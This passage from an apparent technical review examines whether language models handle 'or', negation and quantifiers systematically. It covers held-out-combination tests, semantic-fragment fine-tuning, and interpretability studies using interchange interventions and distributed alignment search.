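Random guessing would score about 25, so Llama's 13.4 suggests that it chose plausible places despite the "neither". But "neither quiet retreats nor empty parks" is a strange answer to the question of where Sammy might go. People who checked the labels found only 73.6% accurate for "neither … nor", compared with 89.2% for "and" and 96.4% for "or". People scored 70% on "or" and 90% on "and", though they answered only ten questions of each kind. The test also measures judgements of plausibility, so it can't isolate the meaning of the conjunction.

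*OrLog* (2026) reports that when models judged whether items matched a search query of the form "A or B", they tended to reject items for not meeting both conditions. The models in effect read "or" as "and", as RoBERTa did in the swap, but word overlap is a less obvious explanation here. This observation comes from reading the models' answers, not from a controlled count.

Models can do better on what people infer from "or" beyond its truth table. *Experimental Pragmatics with Machines* (Tsvilodub, Marty and colleagues, 2024) tested three such inferences using the same designs as earlier studies of people. The best models' results mostly matched the human results.

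Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026), in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, studied a case where the truth table makes a word redundant. Suppose Lucas will relocate to France or Germany early in life, or to Italy or France later in life. A friend asks which places are possible, and he replies, "I will relocate to France or Germany or Italy or …". Ending with "France" adds nothing by the Boolean rules, because

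$$A\lor B\lor C\lor A=A\lor B\lor C.$$

It sounds natural anyway, because each "France" belongs to a different period of his life. Of the people who saw an item like this first, 72.3% repeated the country, compared with 28.2% after a control sentence that only listed the countries.

Boguraev and colleagues gave similar items to 12 older models, the largest of which was Llama 2 7B. Most models with more than about 400 million parameters also favoured the repeated word after the main sentences but not after the controls. However, when the reply had "Italy or", the models were less likely to repeat "France" if the first sentence had "France or Italy" than if it had "Italy or France". Order had no significant effect on people. The two phrases mean the same thing, so the models seem to have relied partly on copying a sequence of words.

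Evidence from inside the models fits this explanation. In Llama 2 7B, the attention heads that copy repeated sequences focused on the second "France" in the main items, and focused on it much less when the order was different. Boguraev and colleagues also took a model's internal state at one "France" and inserted it at an ambiguous "France" in another text. If the original "France" went with studying physics, the model became more likely to continue with "for physics", and likewise for maths.

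The models had therefore kept track of which "France" went with which subject. They would need to do the same if Maria were going to France and Spain for physics and to Germany and France for maths, so this ability doesn't depend on knowing what "or" means. Repeating the experiment with "and" would show how much of the result depends on disjunction.

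## Training on some combinations and testing on others

A good score on a construction doesn't show systematicity if the training data included every combination in the test. RoBERTa, for example, scored almost perfectly on ScoNe-NLI after training, but its training data included all six arrangements of negation. A stricter test leaves some combinations out of the training data. If a model correctly handles "no" with one change of wording and "some" with another, it should also be able to handle "no" with the second change.

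### A grid of quantifiers and replacements

Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?*, used this design for monotonicity. They chose four upward quantifiers, such as "some" and "a few", and four downward ones, such as "no" and "few". They also had seven ways of making a phrase more general or more specific. The training data covered one quantifier with all seven replacements, and all eight quantifiers with one replacement. Here is part of such a grid:

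| | dogs / animals | small dogs / dogs | dogs in the park / dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| some | Train | Train | Train |
| a few | Train | Test | Test |
| no | Train | Test | Test |
| few | Train | Test | Test |

The full grid has 56 cells, 14 for training and 42 for testing. A model might learn that "No animals ran" entails "No dogs ran", and that "Some small dogs ran" entails "Some dogs ran". The test is whether it can then tell that "No dogs ran" entails "No small dogs ran".

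On the held-out cells, BERT scored about 75%, while two recurrent networks scored about 50%, the level expected from guessing. Half of the generated sentences were upward and half downward, so a model that mastered one direction and guessed on the other would also score about 75%, and BERT's score doesn't mean that it had learned most of the rule.

Yanaka and colleagues then added every replacement for one more upward and one more downward quantifier to the training data. BERT now scored 100% on the remaining combinations. Its training data had paired the quantifiers in those combinations with only one kind of replacement, so it must have learned which of the other quantifiers they resembled.

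Accuracy dropped for all three models when both sentences began with "Slowly" or "Near the shore", although these additions don't affect the inference. Yanaka and colleagues suggest that the models relied on how the sentences began.

They also tested nested clauses. "Some dogs ran" has depth 1, "Some animals which chased some dogs ran" has depth 2, and each further clause adds one. The table shows BERT's accuracy:

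| Depths in training | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 100% | 100% | 75.2% | 55.0% | 49.9% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.9% | 53.5% |
| 3 only | 49.6% | 49.8% | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |

BERT had some success with one extra level but scored close to chance with two. The overall score of 77.9% is doubtful, because the paper also reports 85.8% for the downward pairs and 86.8% for the upward pairs at the same depth, and an overall score can't be lower than both.

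The last row is the strongest evidence against composition. BERT mastered the long sentences but performed at chance on the short ones. Fodor and Pylyshyn had said that nothing in a neural network ruled out this kind of gap. The unfamiliar length may have caused the failure, since depth-3 sentences average about 12 words and depth-1 sentences about five. But a model that understood the long sentences by combining their parts should have been able to handle the short ones.

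### Familiar quantifiers with invented nouns

Another approach keeps the sentence patterns and changes the words. English speakers can tell that "All blickets wug" and "Some blickets don't wug" contradict each other without knowing what "blicket" or "wug" means. Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020), in *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, tested whether neural networks could do the same.

One experiment used a generated artificial language with ordinary quantifiers and negation but many groups of nouns and verbs. Four neural networks, all of types older than BERT, were trained on either 20 or 185 of these groups. They scored between 93.1% and 96.2% on new sentences made from familiar words.

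Goodwin and colleagues then introduced new nouns and verbs. In one test, both sentences had the same noun and verb, so the meanings of the new words didn't matter. The networks had particular trouble when exactly one of the two sentences had to be true, as with the blickets. After training on 20 groups, their accuracy on these pairs ranged from 23.7% to 90.7%. With 185 groups, it ranged from 73.7% to 85.5%.

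The training data may explain some of this. Goodwin and colleagues balanced the words but not the logical relations, so the networks may have seen few pairs of this type. But the scores also varied widely between groups of invented words, with standard deviations of 11 to 20 points. A network that used "all" and "some" consistently would have done equally well with every group.

Two other tests started from pairs that a network had classified correctly. The researchers either changed a function word, such as "all" to "some", or swapped the two sentences. Swapping doesn't change the correct answer for pairs in which exactly one sentence is true, but networks trained on 20 groups classified only 57.2% to 66.9% of these pairs correctly after the swap.

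When the two sentences in the original pair have different nouns, a correct answer doesn't show that the network assigned suitable meanings to the new words, though Goodwin and colleagues reason that it must have. The new words had random representations and no training, so the network had no information about whether blickets were a kind of blocket, and some of its correct answers must have been luck. The test with identical words avoids this problem.

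### When the training data settle the answer

A model can also fail a held-out test because the training data didn't contain enough information. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) proposed a standard for ruling this out in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They imagined a simple learner that breaks each problem into steps and memorises the correct result of every step it sees. A training set is fair if this learner would then get every test item right.

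Their simplest example uses true (T), false (F), "not" and the logician's "if", which gives a false result only when the first part is true and the second is false. Four training items are enough:

| Training item | Value of the second part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If T, then F | F | F |
| If T, then not F | T | T |
| If F, then not T | F | T |
| If F, then T | T | T |

The learner has never seen "If T, then not T". But the third item gives the value of "not T", and the first gives the result of "If T, then F":

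$$(T\Rightarrow\neg T)=(T\Rightarrow F)=F.$$

Without the third item, the data would not establish what "not T" is, so a wrong answer would not be evidence that the learner is poor.

Geiger and colleagues built a fair NLI test from sentences with two quantifiers, such as "Every tall kid happily kicks every rock". Its rules allow more than $10^{26}$ sentence pairs, and the models trained on 500,000 of them. In training, the models were also given the correct relation between corresponding parts of each pair, because the imaginary learner gets this information too.

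| Model | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors | 88.0% | 54.0% |
| Tree network, sentences processed separately | 67.0% | 53.7% |
| Recurrent network | 98.4% | 52.5% |
| Recurrent network with attention | 73.7% | 47.3% |
| Tree network, sentences processed together | 99.7% | 80.2% |
| The same with a more powerful way of combining parts | 99.9% | 90.3% |

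The first four scores are even worse than they look, because a program could score 66.7% by counting negative expressions and never answering "neutral". In this dataset, entailments always have an even number of these expressions, contradictions always have an odd number, and the three labels are equally common.

Geiger and colleagues attribute the standard models' poor results to their architecture. The two better models had the correct alignment between the sentences built in. Their success therefore shows that a network can learn the task when given that structure, but not that it would discover the structure itself.

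Whether a test is fair depends on how the researcher divides the problem into steps. Geiger and colleagues require the learner to see each pair of quantifiers, such as "every" in the premise and "no" in the hypothesis. Someone who knows both words could compare them without having seen that pair. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) call this condition too strict. They also point out that Geiger and colleagues present it as sufficient for fairness in one place and as a minimal requirement in another.

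Moisio and colleagues studied COGS, a task in which models translate sentences into logical formulas. In training, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects. The test puts them in subject position, as in "The pizza in the oven burned". By the 2019 standard, this test is unfair. In earlier work, small transformers did badly on it but coped well with new words in familiar structures. Moisio and colleagues made versions of the data with more ways of building a phrase, for instance by adding adjectives and plurals. They found that this variety was as closely linked to success with new structures as with new words. Some earlier failures may therefore come from a lack of variety in the training data rather than from the transformer itself.

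The same question arises for the monotonicity grid. Its training data determine the held-out answers only if one assumes that a quantifier has the same direction with every replacement. That assumption is correct, but the first training set doesn't establish it, so BERT's 75% could be a reasonable response to incomplete evidence. The training pairs also don't establish that "Slowly" leaves an inference unchanged. A person would know this from English they had met elsewhere, and BERT had been trained on a great deal of English before the experiment.

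### Six fragments and a few minutes of training

Richardson and colleagues studied how quickly a model could pick up a construction it had previously handled badly. They used templates to generate what they call semantic fragments, small parts of English with exact rules. Six of them cover basic logic:

| Fragment | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Dave has only visited Israel | Dave didn't visit Russia | Entailment |
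| Boolean "and" | Dustin and Milton have only visited Ecuador | Dustin didn't visit Ecuador | Contradiction |
| Quantifiers | Everyone visited every country | Someone didn't visit Jordan | Contradiction |
| Counting | Nellie has visited Carrie, Billie, John … and Arthur | Nellie has visited more than 10 people | Entailment |
| Conditionals | Dave didn't visit Israel, and if Dave visited Israel then Bill visited Russia | Bill visited Russia | Neutral |
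| Comparatives | Mitchell is the same height as John, who is taller than both Gordon and Erik | Erik is taller than Gordon | Neutral |

Two more fragments test monotonicity. Each logic fragment has 3,000 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs, and the two sets use different names of people and places.

After training on SNLI and MultiNLI, BERT averaged 47.3% on the logic fragments and 62.8% on monotonicity. A few minutes of further training on the fragments raised these scores to 98.0% and 97.8%, while BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI fell by only 1.3 points. Saha and colleagues later reported a similar gain for RoBERTa, from 41.5% to 99.8% on the "and" fragment.

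There are two ways to read these gains. BERT may have already had most of the skill, and the extra pairs may have shown it how to use that skill for this task. Or it may have learned the templates. (Japanese RoBERTa's quick change of behaviour after retraining on swapped particles raises the same question.)

The speed of learning is only weak evidence of a latent skill. Richardson and colleagues also trained models on the fragments without any earlier inference training, and these models mastered nearly all the fragments too. But they scored below chance on standard inference tests, even the GLUE diagnostic set, which covers many of the same constructions. Models can therefore master a fragment without gaining a skill they can use elsewhere.

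BERT still did well on monotonicity pairs with entirely new nouns and verbs, so it hadn't simply memorised words. This rules out only the crudest kind of template learning, and Richardson and colleagues leave open how far the learning extends beyond the fragments.

They also print a negation example that appears to be mislabelled. The premise is that Laurie has only visited Nephi, and the hypothesis that she didn't visit Calistoga is labelled a contradiction, though by their own rule it is an entailment. This may just be a misprint, since BERT's near-perfect scores suggest that the labels were consistent.

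### The Curriculum procedure

Chen and Gao (2022), in *CURRICULUM*, tried to separate a general skill from narrower learning. They collected datasets for 36 phenomena and applied four tests to each:

1. **No extra training:** Test a model that has already trained on large inference datasets.
2. **Brief training:** Give it between 10 and 1,000 examples per label and see whether it improves.
3. **Hypothesis only:** Check how well a model does without the premise.
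4. **Change of difficulty:** Train the model on easy examples and test it on hard ones, then do the reverse.

They measured difficulty by how much the sentences help a model predict the correct label. For an example $x$ with label $y$, the measure is

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x\to y)=-\log_2 f[\varnothing](y)+\log_2 f'[x](y).$$

Here $f[\varnothing](y)$ is the probability that a model gives to the correct label without any input, and $f'[x](y)$ is the probability from a model that receives the sentences. If the sentences raise the probability from one third to 0.9, the result is about 1.4. If they lower it to 0.1, the result is about −1.7, so the example counts as hard.

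The model in the last three tests was a RoBERTa that had trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and Adversarial NLI. These are its scores on the phenomena closest to the fragments:

| Phenomenon | Easy to easy | Easy to hard | Hard to easy | Hard to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean, negation, conditionals and comparatives (each) | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Quantifiers | 99% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Counting | 97% | 52% | 34% | 99% |
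| Monotonicity | 85% | 41% | 40% | 96% |

RoBERTa handled a change of difficulty in both directions on 22.2% of the 36 phenomena and failed to do so on 58.3%. It failed on counting even though its score was nearly perfect when the training and test examples were equally difficult, so without the fourth test, one might have concluded that it had learned to count.

The monotonicity scores may arise because the easy examples are mostly upward and the hard ones mostly downward. A model trained on either group would then learn one direction and wrongly apply it to the other group. Chen and Gao don't report the directions, so this is only a guess.

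The near-perfect scores on Boolean logic and negation don't show whether the skill was latent or learned from templates. The fourth test divides each dataset by difficulty, so if the easy and hard examples share templates, a model that had learned those templates would pass. The hypothesis-only test can't rule this out either, because a model can use both sentences and still depend on the template. It would be better to divide each dataset by template, with some templates in the training set and others in the test set.

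### "Most of most" in larger models

In *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer*, Zhang and Alanwar (2026) trained a language model on single quantifiers, then tested whether it could compose them in phrases like "most of most students". This phrase could describe the share of all students who passed an exam if most students sat it and most of those passed.

One study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to choose among eight quantifiers, from "none" to "all", given a description of a quantity. It then tested the model on 600 phrases with two quantifiers and 300 with three, such as "few of most of most". The model scored 16.4%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A version with an added component for estimating and multiplying proportions scored about 31%.

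The low score is weak evidence about composition, because systematicity concerns combinations of parts that a model can already handle, and the fine-tuned Qwen chose the right single quantifier only about half the time. It also seems to have answered without the explicit fraction that the other version received. If so, it lacked information that the correct label depended on.

The labels are also debatable, because they come from multiplying typical proportions and not from human judgements. With "most" at about 78%, "most of most" gives

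$$0.78\times0.78\approx0.61.$$

Zhang and Alanwar say that 61% is closer to "some" and that state-of-the-art models typically answer "most". That answer may be sensible, because 61% is more than half, which makes "most" true under the usual definition.

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on a simpler rule. They told each model who is in front of whom in a line, listing the facts in random order, and asked about the two people at the ends. In another version, they reworded the same facts, replacing "Amy is in front of Bob" with "Bob is behind Amy". A model that has learned the rule should get both versions right, however long the line is.

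GPT-4.1 did so for 97.0% of lines with four people but only 56.8% of those with 1,024. GPT-5.4 did much better when it reasoned at length before answering, with an accuracy of at least 99.4% on both versions, averaged over lines of up to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people, it scored 94.0% on the original version and 65.0% on the other.

These failures don't show that the models lack the rule, because finding the relevant facts among a thousand others is hard in itself. The successes are also ambiguous. The person at the front of the line is never behind anyone, so a model can answer from one fact about that person without following the chain.

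### Whether anything is still unseen

In all these experiments with pretrained models, researchers controlled the extra training but not the original training text. BERT was first trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, so "no", "few" and "small dogs" were already in its training text before it was trained on the monotonicity grid. This probably helps explain why it did better than the recurrent networks trained on the same 14 cells. Its success on the other 42 may show that it can combine what it has learned, but not that it acquired this ability from those 14.

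The problem is greater for large models, whose developers seldom disclose their training text. Moisio and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which pretrained models handled the new structures in COGS easily. The ordinary text used to train those models already contained such structures, so COGS tested them only on new words in a familiar structure.

Newly generated test items partly solve this problem. A model can't have memorised a line of 1,024 randomly ordered names, and no training text could contain more than a tiny fraction of the $10^{26}$ pairs that Geiger and colleagues' rules allow. But as Jiang and Zhai acknowledge, a model may still be familiar with the kind of problem, or have learned a shortcut for it.

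Invented words are a stricter test, because a model can't have learned any facts about them. When Jiang and Zhai used made-up comparatives in place of words like "taller", Qwen3.5-27B scored 87.1%. With made-up words for directions, it scored only 54.6% on the reworded version, close to chance, even though the prompt explained how each word related to its opposite. Whether a model appears to have a general rule can therefore depend on which kind of word is replaced.

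A few models, such as OLMo, have public training text, so researchers could count how often each quantifier appears with each kind of phrase in that text and check whether accuracy falls for the rarer combinations. A model that has learned a general rule should do about as well on rare combinations as on common ones, if it knows the individual words equally well.

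## Looking inside models while they draw inferences

A program without the general rule for negation could match RoBERTa's perfect score on ScoNe-NLI, so the score doesn't show which procedure RoBERTa used. To find out, researchers have to examine what the model computes between receiving the sentences and giving the answer.

Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a piece of information from the model's internal state. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. An interchange intervention tests whether the model uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose a researcher thinks the network adds the first two numbers and then the third. The researcher runs it on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the part of its state that should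 hold the first sum with the same part from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the researcher is right, the answer changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.

The same test works for negation. Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a model could solve MoNLI, where one noun becomes more general or more specific, in two steps. It would work out the relation between the two nouns, then reverse it if the sentences contain "not". Here is a swap that tests this:

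| Run | Premise → hypothesis | Noun relation | "Not" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Mara is not climbing trees → Mara is not climbing elms | General to specific | Yes | Entailment |
| Donor | Mara is holding a pug → Mara is holding a dog | Specific to general | No | Entailment |
| Recipient with the donor's noun relation | The recipient's sentences | Specific to general | Yes | Neutral |

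Both pairs are entailments, but the predicted result of the swap is "neutral". If the swapped part held the donor's final answer instead of its noun relation, the result would still be "entailment".

### BERT on MoNLI and on sentences with two quantifiers

Geiger and colleagues looked for the noun relation in a BERT that they had trained on SNLI and then on MoNLI's negated pairs. They considered 36 places, made up of BERT's 12 layers at each of the two changed nouns and at the marker BERT uses for classification. Probes could detect the relation at all but two of these places, so probing barely narrowed the search.

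After some trial swaps, they picked the most promising place and made about seven million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of MoNLI examples. They then searched the results for groups of examples in which every swap had the predicted effect. The largest groups had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If swaps had random effects, even one group of more than 20 would be extremely unlikely, so BERT followed the two-step procedure on some examples. But the largest group is less than 4% of MoNLI and includes only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns. The search was not exhaustive and covered only one place fully, so larger groups may exist.

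The 2021 study used harder sentences, from the two-quantifier dataset that Geiger and others built in 2019. BERT scored 88.5% on the hardest version, while a recurrent network scored 46.3%. This weakens the 2019 explanation that standard models failed because of their architecture, since BERT has no sentence tree built in. BERT had some help, though, from blanks that lined up corresponding words and, as in 2019, from training on the relations between phrases.

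Geiger and colleagues then swapped internal states among 1,000 examples to test whether BERT computed relations between phrases, such as "odd idea" and "idea", as a step towards its answer. For almost every type of phrase, they found a sizeable group of examples where BERT did this. The groups were much smaller for the recurrent network. Probes detected the relation between the object phrases in almost all the places tested, but swaps had the predicted effect in only a few.

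#### Learning which part to swap

Swapping a whole state is crude, because a state can hold several pieces of information at once, each spread over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a method that learns which part to swap, called distributed alignment search. Let $h_r$ and $h_d$ be the recipient's and donor's states, and let the columns of $B$ be a set of perpendicular directions, each of length 1. The new state is

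$$\tilde h = h_r + BB^{\top}(h_d-h_r).$$

This replaces the recipient's values along those directions and leaves the rest unchanged. The search adjusts $B$, but not the model, so that the swaps have the predicted effects as often as possible. Intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that have the predicted effect.

For a BERT trained on MoNLI, the best accuracy was 100%, with separate parts of one layer for negation and the noun relation. This figure is from the best of three runs and was measured on the examples used for the search. The scores for an older search method can't be used for comparison because they are identical to those printed for a different task.

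Geiger and colleagues also found that they could split the "noun relation" part of the state into one piece for the premise's noun and another for the hypothesis's, with up to 98% accuracy. BERT had apparently stored "trees" and "elms" separately and had not yet computed which was more general. Swapping both nouns also swaps their relation, so the first test would give the same result whether BERT had stored the nouns or the relation. BERT must still combine the nouns with "not" to get its answers, but the 100% result doesn't show that it does so in the two proposed steps.

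### The Polarity Composition Hypothesis

Those studies examined encoders that had been trained on the task. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, studied small generative models without training them further. They proposed that a model handles negation by determining whether the premise and hypothesis describe the same event and, if so, whether they have the same polarity, meaning that both affirm the event or both deny it.

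For premise $i$, let $m_i$ be 1 if its subject, verb and object all match those of the hypothesis, and 0 otherwise. Let $p_i$ and $p_h$ be the polarities of the premise and the hypothesis, with +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negative one. The answer depends on

$$r=\sum_i m_i\,p_i\,p_h.$$

The model should answer "true" (entailment) if $r$ is 1, "false" (contradiction) if it is −1 and "cannot be determined" (neutral) if it is 0. At most one premise may match.

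| Premise | Hypothesis | Match | Product of polarities | $r$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John did not visit PlaceA | John visited PlaceA | 1 | −1 | −1 | False |
| John did not visit PlaceA | John did not visit PlaceA | 1 | +1 | +1 | True |
| John did not visit PlaceA | John visited PlaceB | 0 | −1 | 0 | Cannot be determined |

#### Which models behave as the formula predicts

Doan and colleagues first tested seven models on prompts like these. In the last column, the model has to find the one relevant premise among three.

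| Model | Event matches | Event doesn't match | One match among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.7% | 94.8% | 98.1% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 93.3% | 98.9% | 89.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.1% | 57.4% | 91.6% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 95.9% | 51.7% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1% | 0.1% | 50.0% |

The last four models failed in two ways. OLMo and Granite usually compared polarities correctly but often answered "true" or "false" when the events didn't match. Llama and Gemma 2 answered "true" almost every time. They may have had trouble with the answer format, so their scores are weak evidence about how they handle negation.

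With three premises, adding or removing "not" in the relevant premise changed Qwen's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as doing so in an irrelevant premise, and Phi-4 Mini's 15 times as much. This fits the formula, in which premises that don't match have no effect.

#### What the swaps found

Gemma 3 also passed, but Doan and colleagues had enough computing power to run the internal tests only on Qwen and Phi-4 Mini. For each quantity in the formula, they learned a 64-dimensional part of the state and swapped it at the end of the hypothesis and at the point in the prompt where the answer begins.

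They chose some donors to rule out other explanations. Suppose both of the recipient's sentences are affirmative and both of the donor's are negative, so that each pair's answer is "true". Swapping only the polarity of the hypothesis should produce "false", whereas copying the donor's answer would leave "true". The table gives the accuracy on whichever control went worst:

| Quantity | Phi-4 Mini, end of hypothesis | Qwen3-8B, end of hypothesis | Phi-4 Mini, answer | Qwen3-8B, answer |
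|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the premise | 68.3% | 70.2% | 41.7% | 15.3% |
| Polarity of the hypothesis | 77.0% | 88.1% | 52.4% | 13.3% |
| Whether the polarities agree | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Whether the events match | 88.4% | 90.7% | 68.9% | 62.9% |

The two separate polarities are easier to find at the end of the hypothesis than at the answer, as one would expect if the models combine them between those two points.

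The lower scores for the separate polarities are better evidence of composition than the scores above 99%. When the events match, the polarities agree exactly when the answer is true, so the swapped part may hold the answer instead of the agreement between polarities. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which it holds. For the separate polarities, the controls rule out copying the answer.

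Doan and colleagues also tested whether the models combine matching with agreement. The recipient had no matching event, so its normal answer was "cannot be determined". They replaced its match value with "the events match" from one donor, and its agreement value with that of a second donor, whose own answer was also "cannot be determined". Swapping both values produced the predicted "true" or "false" in 62.8% to 98.5% of cases, compared with at most 12.5% for swapping either one alone.

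The two parts clearly interact, but perhaps not according to the formula. Doan and colleagues took an agreement value from a prompt without a matching event and put it into a prompt with one. Under the formula, the answer should have stayed the same whenever the two values were equal, but it did so in only 0.1% to 13.5% of cases. That part of the state seems to mean something different when no event matches, or the models may not compare polarities then. The double swap used the same kind of donor prompt, so it doesn't show that the models multiply the quantities in the formula.

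#### Other forms of negation and MultiNLI

Doan and colleagues learned all these parts from sentences with "did not". The part for agreement also worked with "never", "failed to" and "it is not the case that", with at least 96.8% accuracy. So it doesn't depend on a particular negative word, but a part that held only the answer would also pass this test.

They then tried the same swaps on 155 sets of four MultiNLI pairs. In each set, one pair has no negation, one has it only in the premise, one only in the hypothesis, and one in both, and the labels follow the formula. Qwen labelled 80.2% of the pairs correctly, but all four pairs in only 54.8% of the sets. Phi-4 Mini's scores were 54.8% and 18.1%.

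Swapping in the opposite agreement value at the answer gave the predicted label in 83.2% of cases for Qwen and 65.3% for Phi-4 Mini. Swapping it in at the end of the hypothesis did so in only 25.9% and 36.9% of cases. The transfer is therefore weakest where the synthetic sentences gave the best evidence that the models were comparing polarities. Longer natural sentences may delay the comparison, or what transfers may be little more than the answer.

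The formula covers very little English. The synthetic sentences have a person's name, a simple verb and an object such as "PlaceA". The matching rule fails on quantifiers. "No one visited PlaceA" contradicts "John visited PlaceA", but the formula gives 0 because the subjects differ. It would also miss the contradiction between "John did not visit a city" and "John visited Paris", because it requires identical objects and doesn't account for the relation between "city" and "Paris", which MoNLI tests.

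### When the model has to supply an alternative

In Doan and colleagues' task, the prompt contains everything the model needs. Other negated prompts require it to think of something that fits. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, used 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and its counterpart without "not". They compared two possible mechanisms:

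- In suppression, the model thinks of animals and then pushes down the amphibians.
- In construction, it first forms a representation of "not an amphibian", which then favours answers such as "mammal".

Six open-weight models preferred the right answer to a wrong one on 91.8% to 96.5% of the positive prompts, but on only 45.2% to 57.6% of the negated ones. Yet adding "not" shifted their preferences in the right direction at least 95% of the time. Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to attention in the later layers, which promotes words associated with the negated phrase, such as "bird" after "an animal that cannot fly". Blocking that attention raised accuracy on the negated prompts to between 64.2% and 68.7%. These last figures are slightly inflated because they use whichever layer worked best on the same prompts.

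Zhou and colleagues tested which mechanism was at work by translating the output of Llama 3.1 8B's middle layers into the words it promoted or suppressed most. For "not gas", the promoted words included "solid". They used another language model to check the words for relevance, and it identified a promoted word related to the negated phrase in over 80% of examples and a suppressed word related to the original concept in over 30%.

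They conclude that the model does both but relies more on construction. But the two percentages aren't quite comparable. Most places are "not in Asia", so a promoted word can fit that description more easily than a suppressed word can relate to Asia. One suitable word among the top ten in any of nine layers was also enough to count. Blocking attention in the middle layers gives better evidence. It sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, which shows that these layers matter for negation, but not which mechanism they use.

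In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon and colleagues asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They counted how often a model that had correctly answered the ordinary question gave the same answer to the negated one:

| Model | Same answer repeated |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% |
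| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |

Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it, and the researchers found a mechanism that could explain this. Even so, some of these repetitions may not be failures to understand "not". People rarely ask what isn't the capital of Spain, so a model may treat the word as a mistake.

In experiments mainly on Gemma 3 12B, negation weakened the attention that retrieves "Madrid", kept the information that the answer should be a city, and promoted a default city such as Paris. The default depended little on which answer the model had to avoid. When the default was the original answer, the model was especially likely to repeat it.

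Yoon and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to suppression that is too weak. One attention head normally gave about 37% of its attention to words such as "Spain". Negation reduced this to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only to 17.2% when the model gave the same answer.

Their other experiments suggest that promotion matters more. When the model had repeated its answer, removing what the selected heads retrieved from such words left the answer unchanged 94.9% of the time. Doubling the effect of negation on the neurons that favour an alternative reduced this to 58.6%, and doing both reduced it only slightly further, to 57.6%. When a model fails to exclude "Madrid", strengthening an alternative may therefore help more than suppressing "Madrid" further.

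### How far the accounts conflict

Doan and colleagues' account is compatible with the other two because it concerns a different task. A model can compare the polarities of two sentences without having to produce the name of another city. For example, Gemma 3 12B scored at least 94.8% on every part of Doan and colleagues' test, but repeated its answer to more than half of the negated questions.

The findings of Zhou and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of Yoon and colleagues, since both studied how a model finds an alternative. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that builds a representation that depends on the phrase after "not", while Yoon and colleagues describe one that promotes largely the same answers regardless of what it has to exclude. The prompts may explain part of the difference. "Not a gas" points to solids and liquids, but "not the capital of Spain" rules out one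 city without pointing to another. A model could also have learned the link between "not a gas" and "solid" from its training text, without learning a general way to combine "not" with a new phrase. Running the same model on both kinds of prompt would show whether the mechanism changes with the prompt.

### Whether a successful swap reveals the model's own procedure

The main objection to learning which part of a state to swap is that the swap can produce the predicted answer by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed.

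Here is a simple case. A state has two numbers. The first is −1 for affirmative sentences and +1 for negated ones, but later layers ignore it. The second would change the answer, but it is always 0. Now swap along the diagonal between them, from a negated donor into an affirmative recipient:

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

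The second number is now 1, so the answer changes as if the input contained "not". Yet neither number affected how the model handled negation. Also, no sentence produces the new state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about this wider problem of swaps that push a model into unnatural states.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such pathways as facts about the network. They add that in one of the real cases, a choice between two names, swaps gave the predicted answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they would count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues check a direction by removing the part that later layers ignore and seeing whether the effect survives. But Wu and colleagues show that in Makelov and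 colleagues' own small example, even the plainly correct direction would lose 80% of its effect when checked this way.

A more general worry is that a search without limits can match any network to any procedure, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved under fairly weak assumptions in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They reached 100% intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. Doan and colleagues' method is much more restricted, because it can only swap values along straight directions, but this isn't a complete safeguard. In 2023, Geiger and colleagues found that their own restricted search failed on small random networks, as it should, but had some success on very large ones.

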